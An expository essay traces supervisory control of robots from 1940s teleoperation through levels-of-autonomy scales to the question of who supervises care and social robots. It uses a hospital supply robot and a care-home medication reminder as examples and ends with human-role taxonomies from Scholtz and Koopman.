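# Human supervisory control of autonomous robots and who counts as the supervisor

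## Supervisory control and where it came from

Supervisory control divides work between a person and a machine. The person gives the machine instructions from time to time and monitors the results. A computer handles the moment-to-moment control by reading the sensors, comparing the readings with the goal and correcting the movement. Engineers call this "closing the control loop". A thermostat closes a very simple loop, while a warehouse robot closes a more complicated one when a person sends it to a shelf and it steers itself there. The idea developed in the 1960s in work on remote manipulators, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and factory robots.

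In most of those places the supervisor is easy to identify: a trained operator at a console, whose job is to watch the machine and who has the authority to stop it. But robots now also carry supplies through hospitals, coach patients through exercises and keep old people company in care homes. There, several people may share the work one operator used to do, and perhaps nobody does some of it. Whether such a robot has a supervisor, and who that is, depends on what supervising consists of.

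### Manipulators and the problem of delay

The earliest machines in this history had no autonomy. Chun, Rimando and Hamel (2025), in *DOE Robot Perspective*, date the master–slave manipulator to 1948 at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where it was meant to protect operators from radiation. The engineer Raymond Goertz joined two mechanical arms with metal tapes. The operator stood outside a shielded room for radioactive material, called a "hot cell", and moved the master arm while watching through leaded glass. The slave arm inside the cell copied the motion.

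The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan describes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* how electrical and hydraulic servomechanisms soon replaced the tapes and cables, and closed-circuit television replaced the window, so that the operator could be any distance away. The US Navy attached manipulators to submarines, and oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers. The human still stayed inside the control loop, because the arm moved only when the operator's hand moved.

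Control of that kind needs prompt feedback, which is not available over long distances. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and come back. An operator on Earth who sees a gripper drifting to the left is seeing where it was, and it will have moved again by the time the correction arrives. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and William Ferrell, also at MIT, measured how such delays affect the time a task takes. They had people grasp a small block with a simple manipulator under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They found that, under certain circumstances, they could predict the completion time from measures that did not depend on the delay. These were the time the person needed without any delay and the number of corrective movements the task required. Each correction meant another wait, so a task with ten corrections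 would involve 32 seconds of waiting at the longest delay, however skilled the operator.

People adapt to transmission delay without instruction. In experiments with both simple and complex tasks, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted a strategy he called "move-and-wait". They made a short movement "open loop" (without seeing its effect), waited for the picture to catch up, then moved again. This disproved an earlier guess that delay would make remote manipulation impossible. The strategy is slow, though, and it doesn't solve the problem delay causes for force feedback. Sheridan reports that if the machine continuously returns the forces on a distant arm to the operator's hand, a delay makes the system unstable, because the force arrives late and disturbs a movement that has already changed.

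Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed moving the control loop to the remote machine. For work "on the moon and beyond", they described a unit controlled by its own computer, "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". If the computer that senses the gripper's drift sits next to the gripper, it can correct the drift in a fraction of a second, regardless of the distance to Earth. Only instructions and reports have to travel that distance, and they are less urgent. The arrangement is also useful when there is no communication delay because, as Sheridan notes, a machine sometimes has to react faster than a distant human can, to avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object.

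One of Sheridan's students had already tried a small version of this. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, programmed a computer to show a block, a pair of fingers and a strip of ground with two holes in it. The subject had to pick up the block and put it in the right hole. The subject could do the whole job by hand, with knobs and switches, or call up three ready-made routines for the delicate parts: gripping and lifting the block, searching for the narrow hole, and setting the block down and letting go. These routines relied on simulated touch, load and speed sensors at the site. While a routine ran, the program ignored the subject's direct commands, but the subject could switch the routine off at any moment and regained control when it finished.

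McCandlish counted the commands each subject sent, as a rough measure of how much attention the task took, and concluded that the supervisory mode had some advantages where the task was hard to do by direct control. The evidence is modest, because the world was flat and the subjects were three of McCandlish's friends, who together gave several hundred hours. But the thesis shows the change of role clearly. With a good enough command language, McCandlish wrote, "the human can cease being an 'operator' and become a 'supervisor'", and a machine that could not carry out an instruction would ask for another.

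### Teleoperator and telerobot

In Sheridan's usage, a teleoperator extends a person's senses and hands to another place, and in its plain form it continuously reproduces the person's movements. A telerobot gets its instructions in larger pieces. The human gives a computer goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and receives reports of progress and difficulties, along with raw sensor data on request. The machine carries out the task with its own sensors and whatever intelligence it has. Sheridan treats telerobotics as a special form of teleoperation in which the human acts as a supervisor.

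Other writers draw the distinction differently. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) applies "telerobot" to any robot that a person controls from a distance, however autonomous it is, and mentions Sheridan's as the finer distinction. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, describes a spectrum from direct control to supervisory control, which later scales of autonomy divide into steps. Sheridan's distinction is more useful for deciding who supervises, because it depends on what the person does rather than how far away they are.

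Sheridan remarks that supervisory control does not require the subordinate machine to be remote. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, gives an everyday example. A lift operator sees a passenger about to step in while the doors are closing, and presses the "door open" button. Watching an automatic process and overriding it is enough to make the operator a supervisor. The passenger supervises nothing in this example, but in a lift without an operator, a passenger can press the same button and take on the supervisor's role, even though the machine is unchanged.

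The workshop report also distinguishes a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions, adjust them now and then and receive information from a computer that closes a loop through its own sensors, its effectors (the parts that act, such as arms and wheels) and the surroundings. In the broad sense, a computer only has to stand between person and process, condensing data into a display or expanding a short command into many detailed actions, even if no immediate feedback guides those actions. The person at the console may be unable to tell which is happening, since everything passes through the computer either way. The difference matters because a robot that plays back a fixed routine will carry on when something gets in its way, while one that closes the loop can react.

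*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a mid-1980s paper in a later reprint, describes six stages in the development of telerobotics that show how the human's role shifted. In the first, a person works on the task with bare hands, and in the second, through displays and controls. In the third, computer elements improve the display and carry out commands open loop. In the fourth, the computer can also answer questions, run simulations and close the loop itself for short periods. In the fifth, designers split the computer into two parts connected by a communication channel. One part, beside the human, helps with planning and monitoring, and the other, beside the task, acts quickly. In the sixth, one person supervises several of these machines at once.

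Sheridan compares the human's role towards the telerobot to a boss's role towards a human subordinate, and describes the telerobot as serving "an individual person charged with being its supervisor". Sheridan and Hennessy add that a boss gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise the results, and the cleverer the staff, the less the boss need be involved. An assumption behind the comparison is that somebody has appointed the boss, which is true at a nuclear plant or a space agency.

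### Five functions, on one hospital robot

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing (or teaching) the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. In an imaginary example, a dispatcher in a hospital's basement store looks after a robot that carries dressings and infusion sets from the store to the wards.

The dispatcher begins by planning, which includes deciding which ward comes first and whether the orthopaedic order can wait until the lunch trolleys have gone. Planning in the workshop's sense also includes deciding when to shut the automatic process down, so "no deliveries while the lift is under repair" is a plan too. The computer can help by listing routes, estimating journey times or simulating the morning's schedule. It does not decide how much a late delivery to the operating theatre matters compared with a crowded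 corridor, unless somebody has given it a rule for that.

Teaching turns the plan into something the machine can execute. The dispatcher enters the destinations, their order and what to do if things go wrong. In Sheridan's account, such instructions typically take the form of rules that specify one action if the sensors show a certain pattern and another if they don't. For example, if the lift has not come within three minutes, the robot goes back to the waiting bay and sends a message. From these instructions the computer works out a path, wheel speeds and signals to the doors, none of which the dispatcher has specified. The operator of an MIT system in the late 1970s used a handful of button presses to teach an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and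 turned it again. After that, a single button ran the whole routine on any nut.

Then the robot sets off and the dispatcher monitors it. The robot's computer compares the robot's position with the planned path many times a second. It slows the robot behind a bed and steers it around a cleaning cart. The dispatcher sees a dot on a floor plan and an occasional message, and may adjust a setting, such as lowering the top speed during visiting hours, while the automatic control continues. No supervisor of a complex system can be aware of everything at once. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want a display to show only the information needed for the current decision, and to draw attention to conditions that may need action.

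How much a supervisor watches a robot depends a good deal on trust, so it is a poor guide to how much watching the robot needs. A dispatcher who doubts the obstacle sensors will keep checking the camera picture, and if the checking takes too long, will find it quicker to carry the box upstairs. The workshop's members thought that people would normally distrust a new system at first, often rightly, but they also cited a study in which fairly inexperienced operators let a computer do a task despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

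A fallen drip stand blocks the third-floor corridor, so the robot stops and sends the dispatcher a message. The dispatcher intervenes, which means breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to take over by hand. The dispatcher might cancel the delivery, send the robot round by the east wing, or steer it past the obstacle with a joystick, in which case the robot is a teleoperator for the next five metres. The computer has to stop safely, give up control and later resume from wherever the human has left the robot. A nurse who takes the dressings out of the robot when it arrives has not intervened, because ordinary interaction of this kind, however much of it there is, does not change what the robot was going to do.

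Learning comes last and takes the longest. After a few weeks, the dispatcher notices that the lift is always full at noon and moves the big delivery to eleven. The computer helps mostly by storing records. Sheridan and Hennessy imagine a system that keeps its own operating history, so that operators can look up what happened and when, and try out what would happen if they changed something.

The functions run at very different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, new instructions follow an intervention after a longer one, and lessons from experience reach the plans only after a long delay. One person doesn't have to do all of this. The dispatcher in the store does because the hospital set the job up that way. The hospital could instead have had a manager plan, a technician write the rules and a porter press the stop button. It would then no longer be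 obvious who the supervisor is, even for a machine that carries boxes.

### Robots for care and robots for company

As early as the mid-1980s, Sheridan listed aids for elderly and disabled people among the new uses of telerobots, along with warehousing and cleaning buildings. People often confuse two terms that have since become common for such robots. A care robot helps look after people who are ill, disabled or old. A social robot mainly interacts with people, as a companion, a teacher or an aid in therapy.

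Many robots are both care robots and social robots. Paro, a furry robot seal, is a care robot because it serves dementia patients in care homes, and it is also social because it responds to stroking. A motorised hoist that helps to lift a patient out of bed is a care robot with little or no social function. So is the supply robot in the hospital basement, if helping staff counts as care. A robot that practises English vocabulary with schoolchildren is social but is not a care robot. The difference affects supervision because it is much harder to tell from a screen whether a conversation has helped someone than whether a box has reached the ward.

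*Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016), a short review in the journal *Human Factors*, includes both kinds and divides the field into four areas of application. The first is routine work under supervisory control, such as handling parts on an assembly line or delivering packages and medicines; the hospital robot belongs here. The second is the remote control of vehicles in space, in the air, on land and under the sea, for unusual tasks in dangerous or hard-to-reach places. The third is automated vehicles that carry a human passenger. The fourth is social interaction, with robots that entertain, teach, comfort or assist children and people who are old, autistic or disabled.

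In 2016, Sheridan credited teleoperation with success in hazardous environments and in medicine, and supervisory control with success in space and in repetitive industrial tasks. He put self-driving cars and social robots among the fields where research was at an initial stage. Self-driving cars have advanced a long way since then, so his assessment should not be taken as current.

Sheridan also argues more broadly in the review that, regardless of the state of the technology in any one area, humans will control essentially all robots for the foreseeable future. They will do so in one of two ways, either steering the robots continuously as teleoperators or monitoring them and reprogramming them from time to time as telerobots. If that is right, essentially every companion robot in a care home has either a person steering it or a supervisor.

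A manufacturer that sends out new software every few months does reprogram the robot intermittently, but if that were enough for supervision, almost any machine with an internet connection would count as supervised. The dispatcher in the hospital also watched the robot while it worked and could change its goals or stop it in the corridor. In the fields where supervisory control began, the person who programmed the machine was usually at the console when it ran. A companion robot, however, can be reprogrammed by people who never monitor it while it runs.

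It is hard to say who supervises an automated vehicle, since the passenger it serves may have no controls. It is harder still with a social robot. Sheridan's summary of the review's results links supervisory control with space and industry, but lists social interaction without mentioning a supervisor. In the mid-1980s paper, Sheridan suggested that as computers took over more of the planning, the last thing left to the human might be deciding what is good and what is not. In a factory, the operator can decide that on the employer's behalf. With a robot meant to provide company, the person best placed to judge may be the one talking to it, who has usually neither programmed it nor been given any way to change what it does. It is therefore unclear who supervises a companion robot when a care home resident spends the afternoon with it.

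## Levels of autonomy and the human they assume

Engineers usually describe how much a robot does without a person by giving it a level of autonomy, on a scale from "the human does everything" to "the machine does everything". Each level also describes what is left for a single human to do. But a companion robot may have a resident in front of it, a care worker down the corridor and a programmer in another city. Engineers can't assign that robot a level until someone has decided which of these people is "the human".

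### Ten levels for one operator

The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The machines in question were unmanned vehicles with mechanical arms, which worked on the sea floor while their operator sat on a ship. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In their version, the levels are roughly these:

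1. The computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and carries out every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
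8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

The supply robot in the hospital basement could choose its route at any of these levels. Up to level 4, the dispatcher picks the route, with more or less help. At level 5, the screen shows "east wing, six minutes" and the robot waits for the dispatcher to press a button. At level 6, the same message appears with a countdown, and the robot leaves when it ends, even if the dispatcher is away from the screen. For oversight, the step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, because from here on the robot acts unless somebody objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the dispatcher finds out afterwards.

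"The human" on this scale chooses, approves, vetoes and receives reports. The scale cannot show when these roles are split between people, such as a nurse who holds the veto and a manager who gets the reports. It also leaves out anyone the machine acts upon. That omission did no harm on the sea floor, where there was no such person.

The 1978 scale covers choosing an action and carrying it out, but a machine also has to find out what is going on. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages, modelled on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage has its own level. The supply robot might scan the corridors by itself and predict when the lift will be free, let the dispatcher choose the route, and then drive it without help. A single level for the whole robot would not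 show that a person still decides at one stage.

To set the levels, they wanted designers to ask first how the automation would affect the human's own performance. It might raise or lower the person's workload, weaken their situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on and what comes next), lead them to rely on the machine too much, or cause them to lose the skill to do the job themselves. Only then should designers consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. These questions are sensible for an operator who may have to take over, but much less useful for a care home resident who talks to a robot and has no means of taking it over.

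### Supervisory control as a single rung

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, built another ten-level scale by dividing four functions between a human and a computer: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Designers had traditionally given each task to either the person or the machine. Intermediate levels could keep operators involved, so that they would understand the situation if the automation failed.

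Thirty people tried the levels in a simulation in which the automation sometimes failed. Automating implementation helped performance most, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, operators recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Results were worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people without controls, since every participant had a task to resume.

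Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted this approach to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan on that basis and act to reach a task-specific goal "without external control". The goal may come from a person or the robot. Their ten levels differ in whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting.

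| Level | Endsley and Kaber | Beer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control | Manual |
| 2 | Action support | Teleoperation |
| 3 | Batch processing | Assisted teleoperation |
| 4 | Shared control | Batch processing |
| 5 | Decision support | Decision support |
| 6 | Blended decision-making | Shared control with human initiative |
| 7 | Rigid system | Shared control with robot initiative |
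| 8 | Automated decision-making | Executive control |
| 9 | Supervisory control | Supervisory control |
| 10 | Full automation | Full autonomy |

Supervisory control is the ninth level on both scales. The machine does the whole task while a human watches and can override it. On Beer and colleagues' scale, the human monitors continuously, and an override moves the robot to a lower level.

Sheridan uses the term much more widely. In his account, supervisory control runs from planning through intervention to learning, so the dispatcher's morning remains supervisory throughout, even as it passes through several of Beer and colleagues' levels. Typing in a destination and leaving the rest to the robot is executive control, level 8. When the robot meets the fallen drip stand and asks for help, the level changes to shared control with robot initiative, level 7. Steering past the obstacle with the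 joystick is teleoperation, level 2. Only watching the dot on the floor plan, ready to step in, counts as level 9.

The two meanings can cause misunderstandings. If a manufacturer describes a care robot as "under supervisory control", a care home manager who has read Beer and colleagues may expect somebody to be watching it all the time, but supervisory control in Sheridan's sense does not require constant watching.

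### Less interaction, or more sophisticated interaction

Beer and colleagues found two schools of thought about how autonomy affects interaction: that a more autonomous robot needs less interaction, and that it needs, or makes possible, more sophisticated interaction.

The first view is natural for mobile robots. *Autonomy*, a part of the online edition of Michael Goodrich and Alan Schultz's survey of human–robot interaction, describes a measure called "neglect tolerance", the length of time a person can leave a robot unattended. By this measure, a robot that can look after itself for an hour is more autonomous than one that needs help every five minutes. The measure works well for a supply robot but less well for a companion robot, which a resident may ignore for a week out of boredom.

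People in the second school have conversation and teamwork in mind. *Autonomy* offers an alternative scale that runs from direct control to peer-to-peer collaboration with the robot. Collaboration is at the far end because the robot must be capable of full autonomy at the right moments and may also need social skills, so it may be harder to achieve than full autonomy.

Both ideas are still in use, sometimes side by side. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026), an interview study about workplace robots, notes that a delivery robot with more autonomy needs orders only at intervals, and that a social robot needs more autonomy for richer exchanges because it has to perceive and react to people on its own. These statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of interaction. More autonomy reduces the orders and corrections that the delivery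 robot needs, while interacting with people is the social robot's job.

In *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019) define a social robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can operate "without external intervention" in its tasks, whether its designers gave it those tasks or it created them itself. They point out that they chose the word "intervention" as opposed to "interaction". A robot that chats with residents all afternoon can therefore be highly autonomous if nobody has to step in to keep the chat going, but it has very little autonomy if a hidden technician types its answers.

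They started from Beer and colleagues' definition but wanted it to cover learning as well as control, because many social robots learn from people through demonstrations, corrections or answers to questions. They also advise against a single overall score, because a robot's autonomy can differ across perceiving people and its surroundings, modelling them, planning, carrying out plans and, in some cases, learning. For example, some robots plan their own behaviour but rely on a person for all their perception. A high score also need not indicate intelligence, since a traditional manufacturing machine may be fully autonomous with very little of it.

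Interaction is harder to distinguish from intervention when a robot is holding a conversation than when it is moving down a corridor. If a resident changes the subject from the weather to football, the robot's replies change too. If that counted as an intervention, a robot would become less autonomous by responding well to what people say. The reference to the robot's tasks helps here, because following a change of subject is part of the task of conversation. Telling the robot to stop visiting in the afternoons is an intervention because it changes the task itself. Some requests are still hard to classify, such as "come back later", which changes the task if the designers described it as visiting at three o'clock but is part of the task if they described it as visiting when the resident is in the mood.

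The definition also does not specify whose intervention counts as external. Beer and colleagues treat external control as coming from an operator. With a social robot, the resident, the staff and the manufacturer may all be able to intervene in different ways, and the robot may act without one person's intervention while depending on another's.

### Autonomy before the robot starts

All of these scales describe the robot while it is working. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that researchers have used "autonomy" for several different properties. They reviewed 500 papers from two conferences and two journals in the field. Of these, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", without stating or implying a definition. Another 235 defined autonomy, 98 of them explicitly. Kim and colleagues derived six forms of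 autonomy from these definitions and the literature on human autonomy. Some papers used more than one form.

Operational autonomy is the degree to which a robot works without a human operator at run time. This is the ordinary meaning, and 178 of the 235 papers used it. Car makers' levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, belong here because they measure how much of the driving is done without the driver. The levels are defined in terms of a driver, but at level 5 nobody has to drive, so that person may be a passenger.

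Intentional autonomy is the degree to which a robot pursues a goal that it represents internally. A robot that wanders at random has full operational autonomy, since nobody is steering it, but no intentional autonomy. Kim and colleagues treat the two as independent, whereas many earlier models assume that a robot's share of the work shrinks by exactly as much as the human's grows. They think a drone swarm contradicts this assumption, because the operator and the drones can both be heavily involved.

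Shared autonomy is the degree to which operator and robot are both purposefully involved. They can act at the same time, as when a person sets the direction and speed of a robot arm while it picks items off a shelf. They can also take turns, as when someone carries a robot vacuum cleaner from room to room and lets it clean each one. The vacuum cleaner's user is also its operator, which is common with household appliances but much less common with care robots.

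Two further forms of autonomy describe what the robot does at run time. Cognitive autonomy is the degree to which it takes cognitive action, such as making decisions, learning or weighing right and wrong. Physical autonomy is the degree to which it takes physical action, and depends, for example, on whether it can leave a pen or recharge itself. Distinguishing between forms of autonomy may explain some conflicting results. One study in the review reported that more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot, and another reported the opposite. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first study measured how little humans intervened, and the second measured how capable the robot's thinking was.

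The remaining form, non-deterministic autonomy, is the only one about human involvement before run time. It is the degree to which nobody has specified the robot's behaviour in advance. A robot programmed to go "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" has less of it than a robot that is given only a destination and works out its own path. Kim and colleagues admit they don't know how to measure it. One possibility is to count the "if" statements in the code, but however many there are, the program still determines what the robot does in a given situation.

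Only 18 of the 235 papers defined autonomy in this way, but for social robots this definition may matter as much as the ordinary one. A robot that recites a script without an operator has full operational autonomy, even though a person chose every word. A scale that covers only the time when the robot is running would leave that person out.

### One medication reminder, three levels

Kim and colleagues briefly mention a robot that someone has programmed to encourage a patient to take medication. If a robot like this worked in a resident's room in a care home, "the human" in the 1978 scale could be any of three people.

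The robot turns the resident's list of medicines into a timetable, using fixed rules that the programmer wrote. For example, it schedules a tablet that should be taken with food for half past eight. Every evening, the next day's timetable appears on the care worker's phone for one hour. The care worker can change or cancel any entry during that hour, and otherwise the timetable stands. In the morning, the robot drives up to the resident's chair, announces that it is tablet time and holds out a tray. If the resident doesn't take the tablets, it repeats the reminder twice, ten minutes apart, and then sends the care worker a message. The resident can ask it to repeat a sentence, but it has no command for "later" or "not today". Its off switch is near the floor at the back, out of the resident's reach.

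The decision being rated is when to remind the resident. Suppose first that "the human" is the resident. The robot is then at level 10, because it offers no options, asks for no approval and allows no veto. Level 10 fits better than level 7, even though the resident can hardly fail to notice a robot talking about tablets. At level 7 the machine acts and then tells the human what it has done, whereas here the announcement is the action. Even if the announcement counted as a report, the robot has no way to take a correction from the resident.

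If "the human" is the care worker, the same decision is at level 6, because the computer proposes a timetable and goes ahead with it unless the care worker objects within a limited time.

The programmer is the hardest to place on the scale because the level depends on which moment is considered. When the robot gives the reminder at half past eight, the programmer is probably not watching. If the manufacturer keeps a log that the programmer can consult, the robot is at level 8 at that moment. But when the programmer wrote the rule that set the time, the computer contributed nothing to the choice, which is level 1. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the robot has high operational autonomy and low non-deterministic autonomy. If the robot instead learned from experience when the resident was most willing to take tablets, and moved the reminders accordingly, the programmer would make less of the decision,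 but the robot's level in relation to the resident would stay the same.

The same decision by the same robot can therefore be rated at level 10, 6 or 1, or at level 8 if one considers the programmer only at run time. None of these ratings is a mistake, because the level describes the machine's relation to one person and depends on which person one considers.

### Per task and per person

An engineer could reply that this only shows careless use of the scale. Anyone who states a level of autonomy should always specify the task and the person too, and the results no longer conflict once they do.

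There is good support for naming the task when giving a level of autonomy. *Autonomy* reports Christopher Miller and Parasuraman's point that such scales work best when applied to each subtask separately, and that a single level for a whole job is an average. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a systematic review, similarly asks which sensing and acting functions researchers automate, one function at a time. An average would mislead for the reminder robot. A resident who can set its volume with a dial decides everything about the volume (level 1) and nothing about the timetable (level 10), so a level midway between them describes neither function.

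There is also support for defining a robot's level of autonomy relative to a particular person. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* explains that the philosopher and cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation between agents. An agent that depends on another to complete a task is not autonomous from that agent for that task, though it may be for others. On this view, we can't say how autonomous the reminder robot is without specifying from whom.

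The reply removes the contradiction. "Level 6 for the care worker, level 10 for the resident, on the timing of reminders" is a consistent description and more useful than any single number. But it has two weaknesses as a way of finding a supervisor.

Somebody has to list the people involved before applying the scale, which includes no criteria for choosing them. A visitor who drops in at half past eight is also at level 10, and so is the resident, for whose benefit the arrangement exists. The scale treats them alike because it records only what a person can do to the machine and leaves out how the machine affects each of them.

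The other, more fundamental weakness is that each level divides a decision between a computer and one human, which leaves no proper place for a decision made by a different human. The care worker, for example, can't set the volume. Level 10 would mean that the computer decides everything, but the resident decides the volume. Similarly, the timetable may look like level 10 to the resident, but the programmer chose the rules and the care worker let the timetable stand. The resident is subject to their decisions, which a machine delivers, so a resident who wants the tablets at nine would do better to talk to the care worker than to ask for a less autonomous robot.

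*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Different people can hold the four roles in the last item.

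For the reminder robot, the programmer's rules set the times, and the care worker approves them by doing nothing. During the evening hour, the care worker can also override them. After that, the only override is the off switch, which anyone in the room who can bend down can reach. At half past eight in the morning, the resident may feel sick and not want the tablets. The care worker is probably in another room then and will hear about it about twenty minutes later, after the reminder's second repeat.

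## Human roles around a robot and what makes one of them the supervisor

Whether the programmer, the care worker or the resident is the reminder robot's supervisor depends on what each of them may do to the robot and what they can find out about it. Knowing the robot's level of autonomy for each person isn't enough to tell. Researchers have listed the roles people play around robots, often to help designers give each person the right information and controls.

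### Five roles, with goals reserved for one

Several of these lists build on the work of Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, Scholtz (2003) distinguished five roles: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. The roles differ in whether a person can act on the robot's goals, its intentions or only its actions. The reminder robot's goal is for the resident to take the morning tablets. Its intention is the plan for achieving that goal, such as reminding the resident after breakfast. Its actions are the individual steps of driving to the chair, speaking and holding out the tray.

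The supervisor can act on all three. Scholtz's *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), which contains an earlier version of the list, compares the supervisor of a self-driving vehicle to a driving coach with a student at the wheel. As the student improves, the coach can watch less closely and give guidance only when they notice a possible problem. Supervisors monitor the robot and make sure the right person handles any intervention, but they don't have to fix everything themselves.

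An operator changes the robot's actions by adjusting its settings, correcting abnormal behaviour or steering it from a distance, so that it can reach a goal somebody else has set. A mechanic works on physical parts such as the camera, which affects how well the robot can perform its actions, but does not decide what those actions are for. A peer works alongside the robot as a teammate and can adjust its actions to the circumstances, for example by telling it to wait at the lift. A bystander shares the robot's space and has to coexist with it, but can influence a few of its actions at most, as when a robot stops because someone has stepped in front of it.

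Scholtz assumes that only the supervisor may change the robot's goals. The 2002 paper applies the same idea to teammates, whose commands "should not change the nature of the plan or mission". People in other roles may well be able to break this rule. Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, widened the mechanic's role to include programmers, who change the robot's software. Someone who can rewrite the software can usually change the goals too, even without authorisation. Under Scholtz's assumption, the supervisor is therefore the person entitled to set the robot's goals, though the mechanic may have more technical means of changing them.

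One person can also move between roles, as the hospital dispatcher goes from supervisor to operator on picking up the joystick.

### The resident in Scholtz's care facility

One of Scholtz's examples is an elder care facility, where a supervisor oversees the robots, carers operate them, and the robots help look after the residents. A resident's role is harder to classify than a staff member's.

The facility already has a supervisor, and residents don't operate or repair the robots, so a resident must be either a peer or a bystander. A resident who walks to the dining room with a robot for support resembles a peer, because they are doing a task together and "slower, please" is the kind of command a teammate gives. But a resident has probably had no training and has to work out from experience what the robot will do, which is how Scholtz describes a bystander.

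A follow-up paper, Scholtz and Bahrami's (2003) *Development of an Evaluation Methodology for the Bystander Role of Interaction*, also leaves the question open. It illustrates the bystander role with a visit to an aunt in an elder care facility. The aunt has a robot dog, but because of memory problems she can't remember how to make it do some of its tricks, so she asks the visitor to help. The visitor is the bystander. The aunt lives with the dog and plays with it, but the example doesn't assign her a role.

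Despite the name, the bystanders in their experiment interacted directly with the robot. Twenty students each spent ten minutes with a Sony robot dog that responded to five voice commands, five buttons and a pink ball. Each command always produced the same behaviour for half of the students, while for the others the dog picked at random from a set of four to six behaviours. Students in the second group were reluctant to call the dog inconsistent, and some blamed themselves for not understanding it. Several participants also wanted a way to cancel a command.

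The participants were a small group of young science students, so the result may not carry over to care home residents. But it does show that someone can keep pressing a robot's buttons without having much control over it. It also fits poorly with *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, in which Onnasch and Roesler (2020) summarize the bystander as a role without interaction.

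Under Scholtz's definitions, the resident could be a peer or a bystander, but neither may change the robot's goals. A resident who wants the robot to stop coming in the afternoons therefore has to ask the supervisor.

Goodrich and Schultz (2007) added two roles to the list, "mentor" and "information consumer", in the chapter *Problem Domains in HRI* of their survey of human–robot interaction. A mentor is a robot that teaches or leads a person, such as one that coaches a patient through exercises. An information consumer is a person who uses information from a robot without controlling the robot, such as a soldier who looks at pictures from a reconnaissance drone that somebody else flies.

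The additions include roles for both robots and humans, since the mentor is the robot and the information consumer is the human. The chapter also presents Scholtz's five roles as ones that robots can take on, although Scholtz wrote about people. This might not cause much confusion in a factory, where nobody is likely to think that the robot is the supervisor, but it might in a care home. According to the chapter, assistive robots often act as peers or mentors, even though their designers intended them to serve. A robot that tells a patient to do ten more knee bends is leading the exercise, and the patient's position resembles a pupil's. But someone else has decided that knee bends are the goal, and calling the robot a mentor doesn't identify that person.

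### Who has to notice the trouble

One way to identify a supervisor is by authority over goals. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, uses another. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* (2026) describes six roles that people play in running "embodied AI", meaning AI systems that act in the physical world. Each role has an on-site and a remote version. His main example is the robotaxi, a self-driving taxi.

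| Role | What the person does | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one aspect of the machine | Steers the car, from inside or from a distance |
| Supervisor | Watches the machine and intervenes when necessary, even if it has not asked | Sits ready to brake, or holds a remote stop button |
| Decider | Answers the machine's specific questions and approves its proposals | Tells the car whether a traffic light is red or green |
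| Responder | Deals with incidents the machine cannot handle | Works out how to free a stuck car |
| Standby | Stays available to take on another role | Waits in a call centre |
| Maintainer | Keeps the machine fit for use | Charges, cleans and repairs the car |

A person is a supervisor if they must notice problems themselves, and a decider if the machine must notice problems and ask for help. Only the decider can do something else until a question arrives. Koopman separates deciders from responders by the kind of question they get. A decider gets a specific one, such as whether it is safe to drive over an object in the road. Once the question amounts to "what do I do now?", the person has become a responder. Koopman insists that deciders also bear some responsibility for safety, which is disputed in the robotaxi industry.

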